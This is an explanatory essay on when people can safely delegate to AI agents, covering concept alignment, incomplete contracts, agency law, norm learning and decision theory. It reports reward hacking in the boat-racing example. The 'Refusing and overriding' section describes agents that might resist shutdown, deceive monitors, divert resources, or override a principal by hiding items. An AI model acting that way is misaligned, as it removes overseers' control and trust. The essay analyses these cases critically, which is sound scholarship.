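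Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how they plan, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, however much of it is observed. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, since some of the wrong answers that remain would lead to very bad decisions. An observer has to make assumptions about people that observation cannot supply. In their simulations, Rane and colleagues did this by specifying the possible construals and assuming that walkers planned well within them.

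### The pointers problem

Alice's wish is easy to describe because the bakery exists and both she and the observer know what it is. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that many human wishes are harder to describe. People care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees and other people's happiness. Statisticians call these inferred quantities latent variables. People also want the things themselves, not just the appearance of them. For example, someone can want a stranger to be happy without ever meeting the stranger or learning whether they are happy.

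Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds have a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank a world lower only when they notice mass graves, so the system may learn that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

A wish may also refer to something that does not exist. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, an AI system that adopts the person's model of the world will be wrong, and one that uses a better model may find nothing in it that corresponds to the wish. The householder might ask the robot for food that "clears toxins". If nothing in nutrition matches that idea, the robot could buy whatever has the phrase on its label, buy healthy food instead, or explain the difficulty. Knowing exactly what the householder believes would not settle which of these to do.

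If most human concepts were like this, open delegation to a very different kind of mind would be hard. The principal would have to explain more and more background as tasks became more complex, until it was easier to do the work without help. But Wentworth does not think all concepts are like ghosts. Even an alien could discover the pattern that people call "tree", because examining one tree gives information about others. A review published with *The Pointers Problem* adds that people's models of the world change as they learn. Their wishes often survive these changes. For example, people who learned that whales are not fish could go on wanting to protect whales. The review accepts that someone still has to explain how a wish carries over from one model to the next.

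Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, are more optimistic. They think different minds largely converge on similar concepts by default. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can recognise.

They also work out when one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. A concept is certain to translate if it meets two conditions:

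- *Mediation*: once you know the concept's value, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the value from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of a distant one. Any other mind that fully explains what the two regions have in common must therefore contain the information about temperature somewhere in its variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under their assumptions, only concepts that meet both conditions come with this guarantee.

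The guarantee applies only if the two minds make the same predictions. Alice and her observer make different predictions about the door, so the guarantee does not cover them, even though the difference would be easy to explain. It is also unclear how many everyday concepts qualify, since temperature is a much easier case than "the flatmate's food". *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that work on natural latents has too few good examples and connects the mathematics to them too loosely.

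### Modelling a concept without sharing it

The successful observer in Rane and colleagues' simulations represents the notches as passable and the walker as unaware of this. If it adopted the walker's construal instead, it could not point out the shortcut. Rane and colleagues write that modelling construals "creates a shared conceptual framework", but their results support a narrower conclusion, that an observer must model a person's concepts. People often do this without adopting the concepts themselves. For example, a caterer who is not religious can cook a kosher meal by learning which foods and combinations count as kosher, and asking about doubtful cases.

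Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a mathematical theory of modelling what people believe about an AI system's behaviour. They discuss an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as though the hand was holding it. If the system knew what the viewers believed, it could learn that they wanted it to grasp the ball, not just appear to.

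In their theory, a person scores what they see by multiplying the strength they believe each feature has by how much they like that feature, then adding the results. Suppose the kitchen robot asks the householder to score photographs of the fridge, and the two features are "well stocked" and "medicine spoiled". The householder gives 1 to a full fridge and 0 to an empty one. No photograph makes the householder think the medicine has spoiled, so the robot cannot tell from the scores how much they would mind. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs a person forms about everything they see span the combinations of features that can occur. Here, the robot would have to show or describe a fridge with spoiled medicine.

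In Lang and Forré's theory, it is enough that the person's features can be written as weighted sums of the machine's, in a way that fits what the person believes about what they see. The machine may also have many features that the person lacks. This condition is weaker than sharing concepts, but it still rules out some machines. A robot that recorded only package sizes and printed dates could not represent the householder's idea of food that has gone off, because no combination of sizes and dates picks it out. The work is theoretical, and they only sketch how large AI models might supply the features.

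Modelling someone's concepts does not make a machine care about what they value. A burglar may understand perfectly well which ring the owner treasures.

### What people can say

Alice could also say that she would rather go to the bakery but can't get in, which an observer could not learn from her path to the fast-food restaurant. Most people who delegate to AI agents give instructions in words, so the weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning apply only partly to their delegation. They apply more directly to a robot that learns what to buy by watching what people eat.

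Words are particularly useful for giving reasons. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A standard learner infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, because it can't represent that she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple constructed example, that even slightly confusing what people want as a means with what they want for its own sake can cause severe misalignment.

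*Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model to condense the justifications people give for their preferences into general principles. It instructs the model not to highlight details of context, which makes the principles more general but could also remove the detail that explains why someone made an exception.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues reply that using the same words does not prove that two parties share concepts. They draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and each meaning fits everything the linguist can observe. Rane and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding requires a shared conceptual structure, and that fluent language is not enough.

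Quine's argument applies equally to two people, who still delegate tasks to each other. If two meanings fit everything anyone could observe, the difference between them cannot make a delegated task fail. For example, a robot sent to buy milk would bring home the same carton even if it took "milk" to mean "undetached milk parts".

Differences that show up only in unusual cases are more worrying. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. As long as every wolf stood in snow, nobody could have detected the error from the classifier's answers, but a picture of a wolf on grass would have exposed it. Likewise, the householder could test whether the kitchen robot recognises medicine, or only the flatmate's shelf, by putting medicine on another shelf.

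## How social and moral norms complete an instruction

A robot told to "keep the kitchen stocked" may be able to recognise medicine on any shelf, but the instruction gives it no reason to leave the medicine there. When people work for each other, laws, customs and shared norms fill such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI agents will need the same support.

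### Why instructions have gaps

Economists compare real agreements with an ideal, the complete contingent contract. It is enforceable and sets the delegate's reward for every action in every possible situation, so that the delegate always gains most by doing what the principal wants. Nobody can write one for an ordinary job. If just 20 yes-or-no facts about a kitchen mattered, such as whether the flatmate is away or the fridge is working, the contract would have to cover more than a million combinations. Real agreements are therefore incomplete contracts, which leave some cases out.

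Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons why contracts are incomplete. People cannot foresee everything, and it takes time to work out and write down what they can foresee. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept to them. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later or would rather let a judge settle any dispute. Even an agreement that looks complete usually leaves things out. A farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mean to deliver them if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten ones.

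Designers face most of the same limits when they write a reward function for an AI system. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

Adding more terms to an instruction can even make the results worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding the easily measured parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. A householder who scored the robot on how full the shelves were might end up with shelves full of food that nobody eats. This makes it harder to replace shared understanding with longer instructions and more measurements.

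### The boxes and the vase

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, which they take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. One day there is a vase in its path. The vase does not affect the reward, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover would walk around it, even if she were also paid by the box and her contract had no term about vases.

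The difference is that the mover subtracts from her pay what she expects to suffer if other people judge that she did wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns $2 per box and can move 100 boxes in a shift by the direct route or 90 by the detour. Breaking an ordinary vase would cost her $150, counting the bill for the damage, the risk of losing future work and her own embarrassment.

| | Direct route, breaking the vase | Detour |
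|---|---|---|
| Robot | $200 | $180 |
| Mover, ordinary boxes | $200 − $150 = $50 | $180 |
| Mover, urgent medical equipment | $200 | $180 − $500 = −$320 |

In the last row, the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients. People would blame the mover for the delay, which the table counts as a loss of $500, but not for breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add a harder case, in which the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. It is then unclear what the mover should do.

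A rule such as "never break a vase" or "disturb your surroundings as little as possible" would correct the robot's first mistake but give the wrong result in the medical case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out how a community would judge an action, whatever its norms are.

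These unwritten terms protect both sides, and both sides know them. The principal can hire the mover without mentioning vases, and the mover can accept without worrying that she will have to finish the job even if the principal locks her out. This is a fairly undemanding form of common ground. The two may be strangers, and the mover may think the vase is hideous. She only has to know how other people would judge her for breaking it, and care about their judgment.

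A machine would need knowledge of the norms and a substitute for caring about them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think fines and lost reputations would be difficult to apply to machines, but they see a natural counterpart to guilt and shame. Designers could make a machine assign a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful.

Their robot has no information about norms beyond its reward, unlike most AI agents today. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *NormGym* tests how agents learn unfamiliar norms, point out that language models may already have picked up familiar social knowledge in training. An agent that runs on such a model probably does not need a warning about vases. Gaps in an instruction are harder to fill when they depend on norms that are local, new or disputed.

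### What a reasonable delegate would do

Courts have long had to decide what incomplete instructions allow. In American law, a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of this law, an agent has authority to act when it "reasonably believes" that the principal wishes it to. Section 2.02, which appears in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense.

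According to the same section, an agent that knows what the principal means by a word should use that meaning. Otherwise, it should interpret the word as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. If the kitchen robot knows that the householder drinks oat milk, "the usual milk" means oat milk. If not, the phrase means what a sensible housemate would take it to mean. The first part of the rule draws on personal common ground, and the second on communal common ground.

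A delegate needs background knowledge to judge what is "reasonable". In a case that Open Casebook describes, a lawyer whose job was tax and estate planning signed a client's hospital admission form, which included an agreement to arbitrate disputes. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. Most people can see that this is not part of a tax lawyer's job, but a delegate without that background might treat it as routine paperwork.

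The legal standard mainly concerns the interpretation that an agent reaches, so an AI agent could perhaps meet it by consistently reading instructions as a reasonable person would, even if it did not think as people do. But the rule also refers to what the agent knows and understands, and Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that researchers are still working out how to establish what an AI agent "knows".

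Kolt considers an instruction that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed as a test: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, whom to sell to and how to market the products. Kolt thinks the law of agency is a good guide to this kind of discretion. Under that law, agents must keep interpreting their authority as the work goes on, and must sometimes ask for clarification. They also owe the principal a duty of loyalty, so the principal doesn't have to forbid every way of exploiting a gap in the instruction. But an agent that asks too many questions takes up so much of the principal's time that it is hardly worth having.

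Other parts of the law fit AI agents badly. The official commentary on the Restatement does not recognise computer programs as legal agents "at present", and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses the law to identify problems, without assuming that it applies to AI agents directly. The usual remedies have their own limits:

- *Incentives* rely on self-interest, which AI agents may not have. Giving them some would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many of their failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix.
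- *Monitoring* is difficult when agents work faster than people can follow, or do work that people cannot easily evaluate.
- *Enforcement* is uncertain because it is unclear how anyone could fine or shame an AI agent.

The mover avoids the vase partly because she might have to pay for it, but a robot has no money. Kolt proposes dividing liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents. An owner who has to pay for broken vases has a good reason to choose a robot that avoids them, even though the robot itself faces no penalty. But liability only gives people a reason to want a careful robot, and someone still has to build one that recognises what counts as damage.

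### Whether the competences come as a bundle

Filling gaps in an instruction takes some knowledge of language, cause and effect, social life, and right and wrong. In the last of his 2022 Uehiro lectures on ethics and AI, Railton argued that in people these abilities form "a bundle, not separate strands". They develop together from infancy, and he doubts that any could develop fully without the others.

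Language is his main example. A competent speaker follows the norms of conversation, interprets other people charitably, works out their motives, notices when they are lying, and allows for how coercion or unequal power can distort what they say. Suppose that, after a long argument with the householder, the flatmate tells the robot, "Fine, take my shelf." Taken literally, this is permission, but anyone who had heard the argument would hesitate before moving the medicine.

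Railton concludes that designers who want AI systems to use language as well as people do will have to give them moral competence too. He points to evidence that the same brain network is involved in remembering the past, imagining the future, thinking about other minds and making moral decisions. He also discusses Gato, a single model DeepMind had just announced that could hold dialogues, label images, play games and control movement. He leaves open whether such systems understand anything, but claims that even without full understanding, they could become sensitive to the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately.

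The evidence about the brain shows how people do these tasks, but a machine might do them differently. The conclusion also applies only to systems with human-level competence, and a kitchen robot may need much less. Language models provide mixed evidence. They seem to learn language and a good deal of social knowledge from the same training, which fits the idea that these abilities come as a bundle. Yet models that converse fluently can be poor at learning an unfamiliar community's norms. The best model Li and colleagues tested completed its task without breaking a hidden norm only 55.3% of the time. Railton could reply that these models are not yet fully competent speakers. But if a speaker counts as fully competent only when it also has moral competence, the bundle idea is true by definition and is little help in predicting how machines will develop.

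### Learning norms through practice

Chai and Railton think AI agents should control their own behaviour in light of core ethical principles, such as limits on harm, coercion, deception and breaking agreements. They doubt that fixed rules are enough, so they think applying these principles takes practice. Children's moral development depends on learning to see a situation from several perspectives, predict the results of an action and plan with other people, and Chai and Railton think AI agents will need a comparable "upbringing".

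They also explain why this might not work as well for machines. Evolution favoured people with social emotions and a tendency to cooperate. AI agents learn from data that people produced, but they have no such evolutionary history. Giving them more autonomy is therefore riskier than giving it to a growing child.

General principles also leave out much of what a newcomer has to learn. The robot cannot work out from a rule against harming others which mug is the flatmate's favourite, or that nobody in the flat runs the dishwasher after ten. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues call the ability to learn such things *normative competence*. Li and colleagues, who include Hadfield, describe it as noticing signs of disapproval, working out which behaviour caused them, and acting differently afterwards. Their example is a new worker in a care home, who has to learn where to walk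 without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel. Many such norms are arbitrary, but people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent real harm.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that people often express disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which do not reveal the offence. If the flatmate goes quiet, the robot may not know whether the problem is the mug, the dishwasher or the missing cheese. In the paper's experiments, language models tended to copy a group's irrelevant habits along with the norm that the group enforced. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests looking for shared behaviour that people's individual desires do not explain. For example, if both residents want the last of the coffee but always leave it, they are probably following a norm.

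An agent that could predict disapproval perfectly could still behave badly, by using its predictions to find violations that nobody will notice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield refer to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer from whose viewpoint people judge their own conduct. This suggests a stricter standard, under which an agent avoids what a fair observer would condemn, even when nobody is watching.

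Norms also have gaps, and people turn to courts and other institutions when they disagree about what a norm requires. Hadfield and her colleagues therefore want to build similar institutions for AI agents. One possibility is a panel of citizens whose rulings an agent could look up during a task. The agent would still have to recognise doubtful cases, but would not have to resolve them alone.

### Corporations as delegates

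People regularly delegate to banks, removal firms and other companies. A company has no unified psyche, feelings or moral outlook of its own, but it can pursue goals, cooperate, keep or break rules and respond to penalties, and the law can hold it accountable. Chai and Railton argue that if this is enough for companies to follow norms, it could be enough for AI agents too.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems that work by optimisation cannot recognise norms, and that people must therefore never delegate accountability for normative judgments to them. But people can delegate a decision and remain accountable for it. A householder can let a robot decide what to put on which shelf and still be fully responsible for what it does. Finding out whether the robot makes those decisions well requires tests, because an argument about its architecture cannot settle the question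 alone.

The comparison with corporations has a different weakness, because corporations are made up of people. If a removal firm's contract does not mention vases, the firm still avoids breaking them because its employees have an ordinary understanding of other people's property. The example shows that the party to the agreement does not need this understanding itself, as long as someone who does the work has it. An AI agent that refers doubtful cases to a person is more like a corporation in this respect than an agent that works alone.

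### Whose norms the agent should follow

Shared understanding is harder to define when people disagree. The householder may think any food past its date can go in the bin, while the flatmate thinks nobody should touch another person's shelf. A robot that fully shared the householder's outlook would then be a worse delegate from the flatmate's point of view. The robot also needs to understand the claims of people who never gave it an instruction. Kolt similarly argues that AI agents should be loyal to wider social interests as well as to their users.

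Chai and Railton recommend starting from principles widely accepted across cultures, while leaving room for different values. They point out that medicine, public safety and education have developed workable standards despite continuing disagreement. They also concede that wide acceptance does not make a principle correct, since minority views have often later prevailed.

It is also unclear who should choose the principles. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) contrast democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide, with approaches that defer to experts on normative questions. Either could produce general rules but could not settle every disagreement in a particular kitchen.

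Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal handles local differences better, because the agent learns whatever norms the community enforces. But some communities enforce unjust norms. If neighbours shunned any shopkeeper who served a certain minority, an agent that only predicted their disapproval would learn to turn those customers away. An agent therefore needs both general principles to rule out such norms and local learning to apply those principles sensibly.

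### Refusing and overriding

An agent that takes other people's claims seriously will sometimes act against its principal's wishes. Chai and Railton want agents that can object to bad instructions, and they note that children in a range of cultures begin at age three or four to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. The law of agency also allows some disobedience. Kolt explains that an agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones, and that interpreting an instruction reasonably can sometimes mean departing from the principal's exact words.

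An agent that wrongly objects to an instruction could also do more than refuse it. Chai and Railton themselves warn that, to achieve their goals, AI agents might resist being turned off, deceive the people who monitor them or secretly divert resources. An agent committed to a mistaken moral principle might do the same to uphold it.

Whether an agent is justified in disobeying depends partly on how it disobeys. If the householder tells the robot to throw out the flatmate's medicine, the robot could refuse and explain why, leaving the medicine in the fridge until the two residents settled the matter. If it hid the medicine or locked the fridge, it would be taking the decision away from them. The robot can justify refusing if it has good grounds for thinking the order may be wrong, but it can justify overriding the householder only if its own judgment is better. Refusing can also do harm, for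 example if the fridge is broken and the medicine needs to be moved.

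## The case that reliability is enough

On the reliability view, a robot with a good record and adequate checks can look after the kitchen without understanding ownership or illness. People have long delegated work to animals, whose minds are unlike their own, and to advisers whose goals differ from their own.

### Working animals

In *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argues that people should compare robots to animals rather than humans. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she explains that artificial intelligence works nothing like human intelligence, but that people have worked for millennia with animals that sense, learn and make their own decisions. Oxen ploughed fields, horses carried riders and pigeons delivered mail without needing to think like humans. The psychologist B. F. Skinner even worked on a project,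 later cancelled, to have pigeons guide missiles. In *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, an interview with Kozlov, Darling adds that animals made useful partners because their skills were so different from ours.

Darling also notes that medieval courts tried animals for crimes, with juries and defence lawyers. This seems absurd now because nobody expects a pig to follow human morals. Darling sees the same mistake in proposals to hold robots accountable or to program human morals into them. Since the earliest known laws, people have found ways to assign responsibility to humans when an ox wanders into the street and gores someone.

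Oxen and horses are an imperfect example because they share a good deal with people. Like its rider, a horse does not want to fall into a ditch, so it may avoid one the rider has not seen. African giant pouched rats are a clearer example. Trainers in Tanzania and Mozambique teach them to detect tuberculosis by sniffing sputum samples, though a rat presumably has no concept of the disease.

Clinics can rely on the rats because researchers have measured how well they do. *Rats sniff out pulmonary tuberculosis from sputum*, a meta-analysis of seven studies, covers 53,181 samples from 24,600 patients. The rats picked out 86.7% of the samples with tuberculosis and passed over 88.4% of those without it. According to *Reproducibility of African giant pouched rats detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, a rat can check as many samples in 20 minutes as a technician with a microscope does in four days.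 When rats rechecked samples that technicians had already examined, the number of new cases detected rose by 39% to 53%, depending on the year and the city.

The same record shows that whether a clinic can safely rely on the rats depends on how it uses their results as well as on how accurate they are. When results are counted by patient instead of by sample, the rats identify 81.3% of people with tuberculosis and clear 73.4% of people without it. If 100 out of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the rats would flag about 81 of them, along with about 239 people who did not have it, so only about a quarter of the flagged patients would be ill. A clinic could not safely treat everyone the rats flagged, since most would not have tuberculosis, but it could safely give those patients a second, more precise test and find cases it would otherwise have missed.

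### Advisers with different interests

Human advisers usually understand the world much as their clients do, but they may want different things. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay, and a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. People still delegate to them because their competence outweighs the difference in interests.

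Herrmann and colleagues work out when a principal should accept the same bargain with an AI agent. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the range of options and problems open to it. The principal is usually unsure about all three. The answer also depends on whether the principal is willing to delegate any decision (universal delegation) or only decisions of a particular kind (context-specific delegation).

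### Handing over every decision

Suppose first that the principal and the agent have the same values and differ only in their beliefs. One of the paper's examples has two possible states of the world. These could be that the milk in the fridge is good and that it is off. The householder, who is at work, must decide whether to keep the milk or throw it out. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice −1. The householder thinks the two states are equally likely, so either choice has an expected value of 0.

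The robot can smell the milk, but it is never certain:

| | Robot's probability that the milk is good | Value of keeping it, by the robot's estimate | Value of throwing it out, by the robot's estimate | Robot's choice | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk is good | 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Keep | 1 |
| Milk is off | 10% | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Throw out | 1 |

The robot makes the right choice whether the milk is good or bad, so delegating is worth 1 and deciding alone is worth 0. The householder can work this out without knowing which it is.

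That settles a single decision. To be willing to hand over any decision whatever, the householder must meet a condition that Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call total trust. On learning that the delegate expects a quantity X to be at least t, the principal must also expect X to be at least t:

E(X | the delegate's expectation of X is at least t) ≥ t

Here E is the principal's own expectation, and the condition has to hold for every quantity and every value of t. If the householder learns that the robot is at least 90% sure the milk is off, the householder must become at least 90% sure too. The householder would in fact become completely sure, because the robot is that confident only when the milk is off. Total trust allows this because it sets only a minimum for the householder's confidence. Despite the name, meeting the condition does not imply good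 will, so Baier would call it a kind of reliance.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal who shares the delegate's values should be willing to hand over every decision if, and only if, the principal totally trusts the delegate. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. An example shows why a principal without total trust should hold back. Suppose a shop sells surprise bags of groceries, and the robot estimates their value in whole dollars. The householder thinks that the bags the robot values at $10 or more are really worth $8 on average. If the choice is between a bag and $9.50 in cash, the robot will take the bag whenever its estimate is at least $10, and the householder will expect to lose $1.50 each time. The householder should therefore not hand over this decision.

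They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the delegate's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every subject, by any reasonable measure of accuracy. When values are the same, universal delegation therefore depends only on reliability, but the delegate has to be reliable about everything, and hardly anyone is. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They also describe an "anti-expert", who is 80% confident of whichever possibility is false. Such a robot would always keep the bad milk and throw out the good, so delegating to it would be worth −1.

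### When values differ as well

Herrmann and colleagues then allow the agent's values to differ from the principal's. They prove that universal delegation is rational if and only if the agent shares every preference between acts that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. So if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, the principal must not think it less likely after learning this.

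The proof is in a longer version of the paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), and rests on several assumptions. The most important are that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is rich. "Rich" means that for any two acts, the range also includes doing the first if some event happens and the second if it does not.

The theorem therefore supports part of the common-ground view, because universal delegation requires a kind of agreement, though only a conditional one. A patient who wants to avoid an operation may seem to disagree with a doctor who recommends it, but they agree in the theorem's sense if the patient would choose the operation after learning what the doctor believes and values.

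The agreement is also about which acts are better and which events are more likely, not about concepts or reasons. In principle, a robot with no concept of illness could meet the condition by ranking every possible act as the householder would, even in unusual cases, such as what to do with the medicine when the fridge breaks down. But it is hard to see how it could do that without something that worked much like an understanding of illness.

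### Disagreement that does no harm

Context-specific delegation requires much less. In another of the paper's examples, someone will offer the principal a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal does not yet know the price, x, and thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The agent has the same values and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the two forecasts are equally likely but both far too cautious, believing that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never rains when it says 40%.

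If the ticket costs $0.50, the agent buys it only when it forecasts a 60% chance of rain. It always rains after that forecast, so the principal makes $0.50 on each ticket. The agent makes this forecast half the time, so delegating is worth $0.25 on average. A principal who decided alone would gain nothing on average, because the ticket's average value is also $0.50.

At a price of $0.90, the agent and the principal disagree. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% values the ticket at $0.60 and refuses it. A principal who knew the forecast would buy it for a certain profit of $0.10. The disagreement does no harm, however, because a principal without the forecast would refuse the ticket too.

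| Price of ticket | Principal decides alone | Agent decides | Principal hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

At every price, delegating is at least as good as deciding alone, so the principal can safely hand over all simple bets on rain. The last column shows that using the agent as an adviser would be better still, but that takes the principal's time and works only if the principal knows how to read the forecasts.

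A slightly wider range of decisions changes the answer. Suppose the seller offers a $0.90 ticket with a full refund if the agent's forecast is 40%. A principal who decides alone should buy it, since half the time it costs nothing and half the time it makes $0.10, for an average gain of $0.05. The agent never gains from buying the ticket and refuses it when its forecast is 60%. Delegating is therefore worth nothing, and the principal should keep this decision. The proof of the theorem likewise constructs a decision that matters only when the principal and the agent disagree, which is always possible if the range of decisions is rich enough.

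An instruction such as "keep the kitchen stocked" falls between a bet on rain and universal delegation. It covers buying food, storing it and throwing it out, and each extra kind of decision makes it more likely that some hidden disagreement will matter. Delegation is still worthwhile if the gains on decisions that are likely to come up outweigh the losses on the rest, even if the householder would sometimes prefer a different choice from the robot's. A loss of five cents on an unusual ticket is easy to outweigh, but the loss of the flatmate's medicine is much harder to outweigh.

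### Weighing accuracy against values

Herrmann and colleagues propose a way to score a delegate before anyone knows which decisions will come up. They consider only gambles that the delegate can accept or reject, where rejecting pays nothing. A delegate's expected loss is how much less it would earn on average than someone who knew the outcomes in advance, counting both the money it loses on bad gambles and the winnings it misses on good ones. If the principal and the delegate would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the delegate's expected loss is no greater than the principal's own.

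The delegate's values affect this score only through its choices. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. She always opens it, and makes 2 on average. Before Bob decides for her, he learns one of the two numbers not in the box. If he shared her values, this knowledge would raise her average to 2.33.

But Bob has a bias that Alice cannot predict. Half the time, he values whatever is in the box at 4 more than she does, so he opens it regardless of what he knows. The other half, he values it at 3 less, so he opens it only if he has ruled out the −5. The average drops to 1.92, and Alice should decide for herself. A difference in values does harm only when it changes what the delegate does. If Bob's bias were only half a point in either direction, it would not change any of his choices, and Alice would get the full 2.33.

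### Reach

An agent with greater reach than its principal may face different decisions. When the two face different gambles, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the average winnings from the expected loss, so a lower score is better. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open any box whose average payoff is at least zero. Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five.

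| Possible payoffs | Average payoff | Opened? | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

If each is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and Bob scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, although he is no wiser than she is.

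She should do so even if he charges for it, as long as the fee is below 1.23 per box, since Alice makes 0.67 per box on average and Bob makes 1.90. The gap between their scores is 1.46, which overstates how much she should pay because the scores also count the winnings that each of them misses. A fee of 1.40, for example, would leave her worse off than if she had kept to her own boxes.

In an extreme case, Alice could gain by delegating to someone who wanted her to do as badly as possible, if his worst option was better for her than her own best one. The options within a delegate's reach can also rule it out, even if it shares the principal's values. Herrmann and colleagues mention that AI agents may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may get into situations that people would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Even a well-meaning agent could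 do badly in such situations.

This gives principals a way to manage differences in values that they cannot remove. If the householder gives the robot a payment card with a limit of $100 a month, the robot's values stay the same, but its mistakes about what to buy can cost no more than $100 a month.

### Conditions for relying on a delegate

The theorems do not tell a householder which tasks to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, in which Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for delegating to people and AI agents, is more practical. Several of the features it considers bear on how much a principal needs to know about the delegate. Two kitchen tasks show how they differ:

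| | Buying oat milk | Clearing out the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone verify the result? | Yes, by looking at the carton | Only in part, since nobody may remember what was there |
| Can someone reverse it? | Yes, by returning the carton | No, once the rubbish has gone |
| Is the robot's access bounded? | Yes, to one purchase at one shop | No, it can remove anything in the fridge |
| How critical is the task? | A mistake spoils breakfast | A mistake could endanger the flatmate's health |
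| Who is accountable? | The shop or the householder | Unclear, since some of the food and the medicine belong to the flatmate |

A householder could leave the first task to almost any robot, but the second requires either a robot whose judgment the householder has good reason to rely on or a change to the task, such as having the robot put old items in a box for the residents to look through.

The reliability view depends most on verification. If a program has to pass a good set of tests, or a proof has to pass a computer check, the principal may not need to know anything about the delegate. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so Tomašev and colleagues think it requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision. They recommend "contract-first decomposition", in which the principal hands over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the principal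 splits the task into smaller parts until an available check can verify each one.

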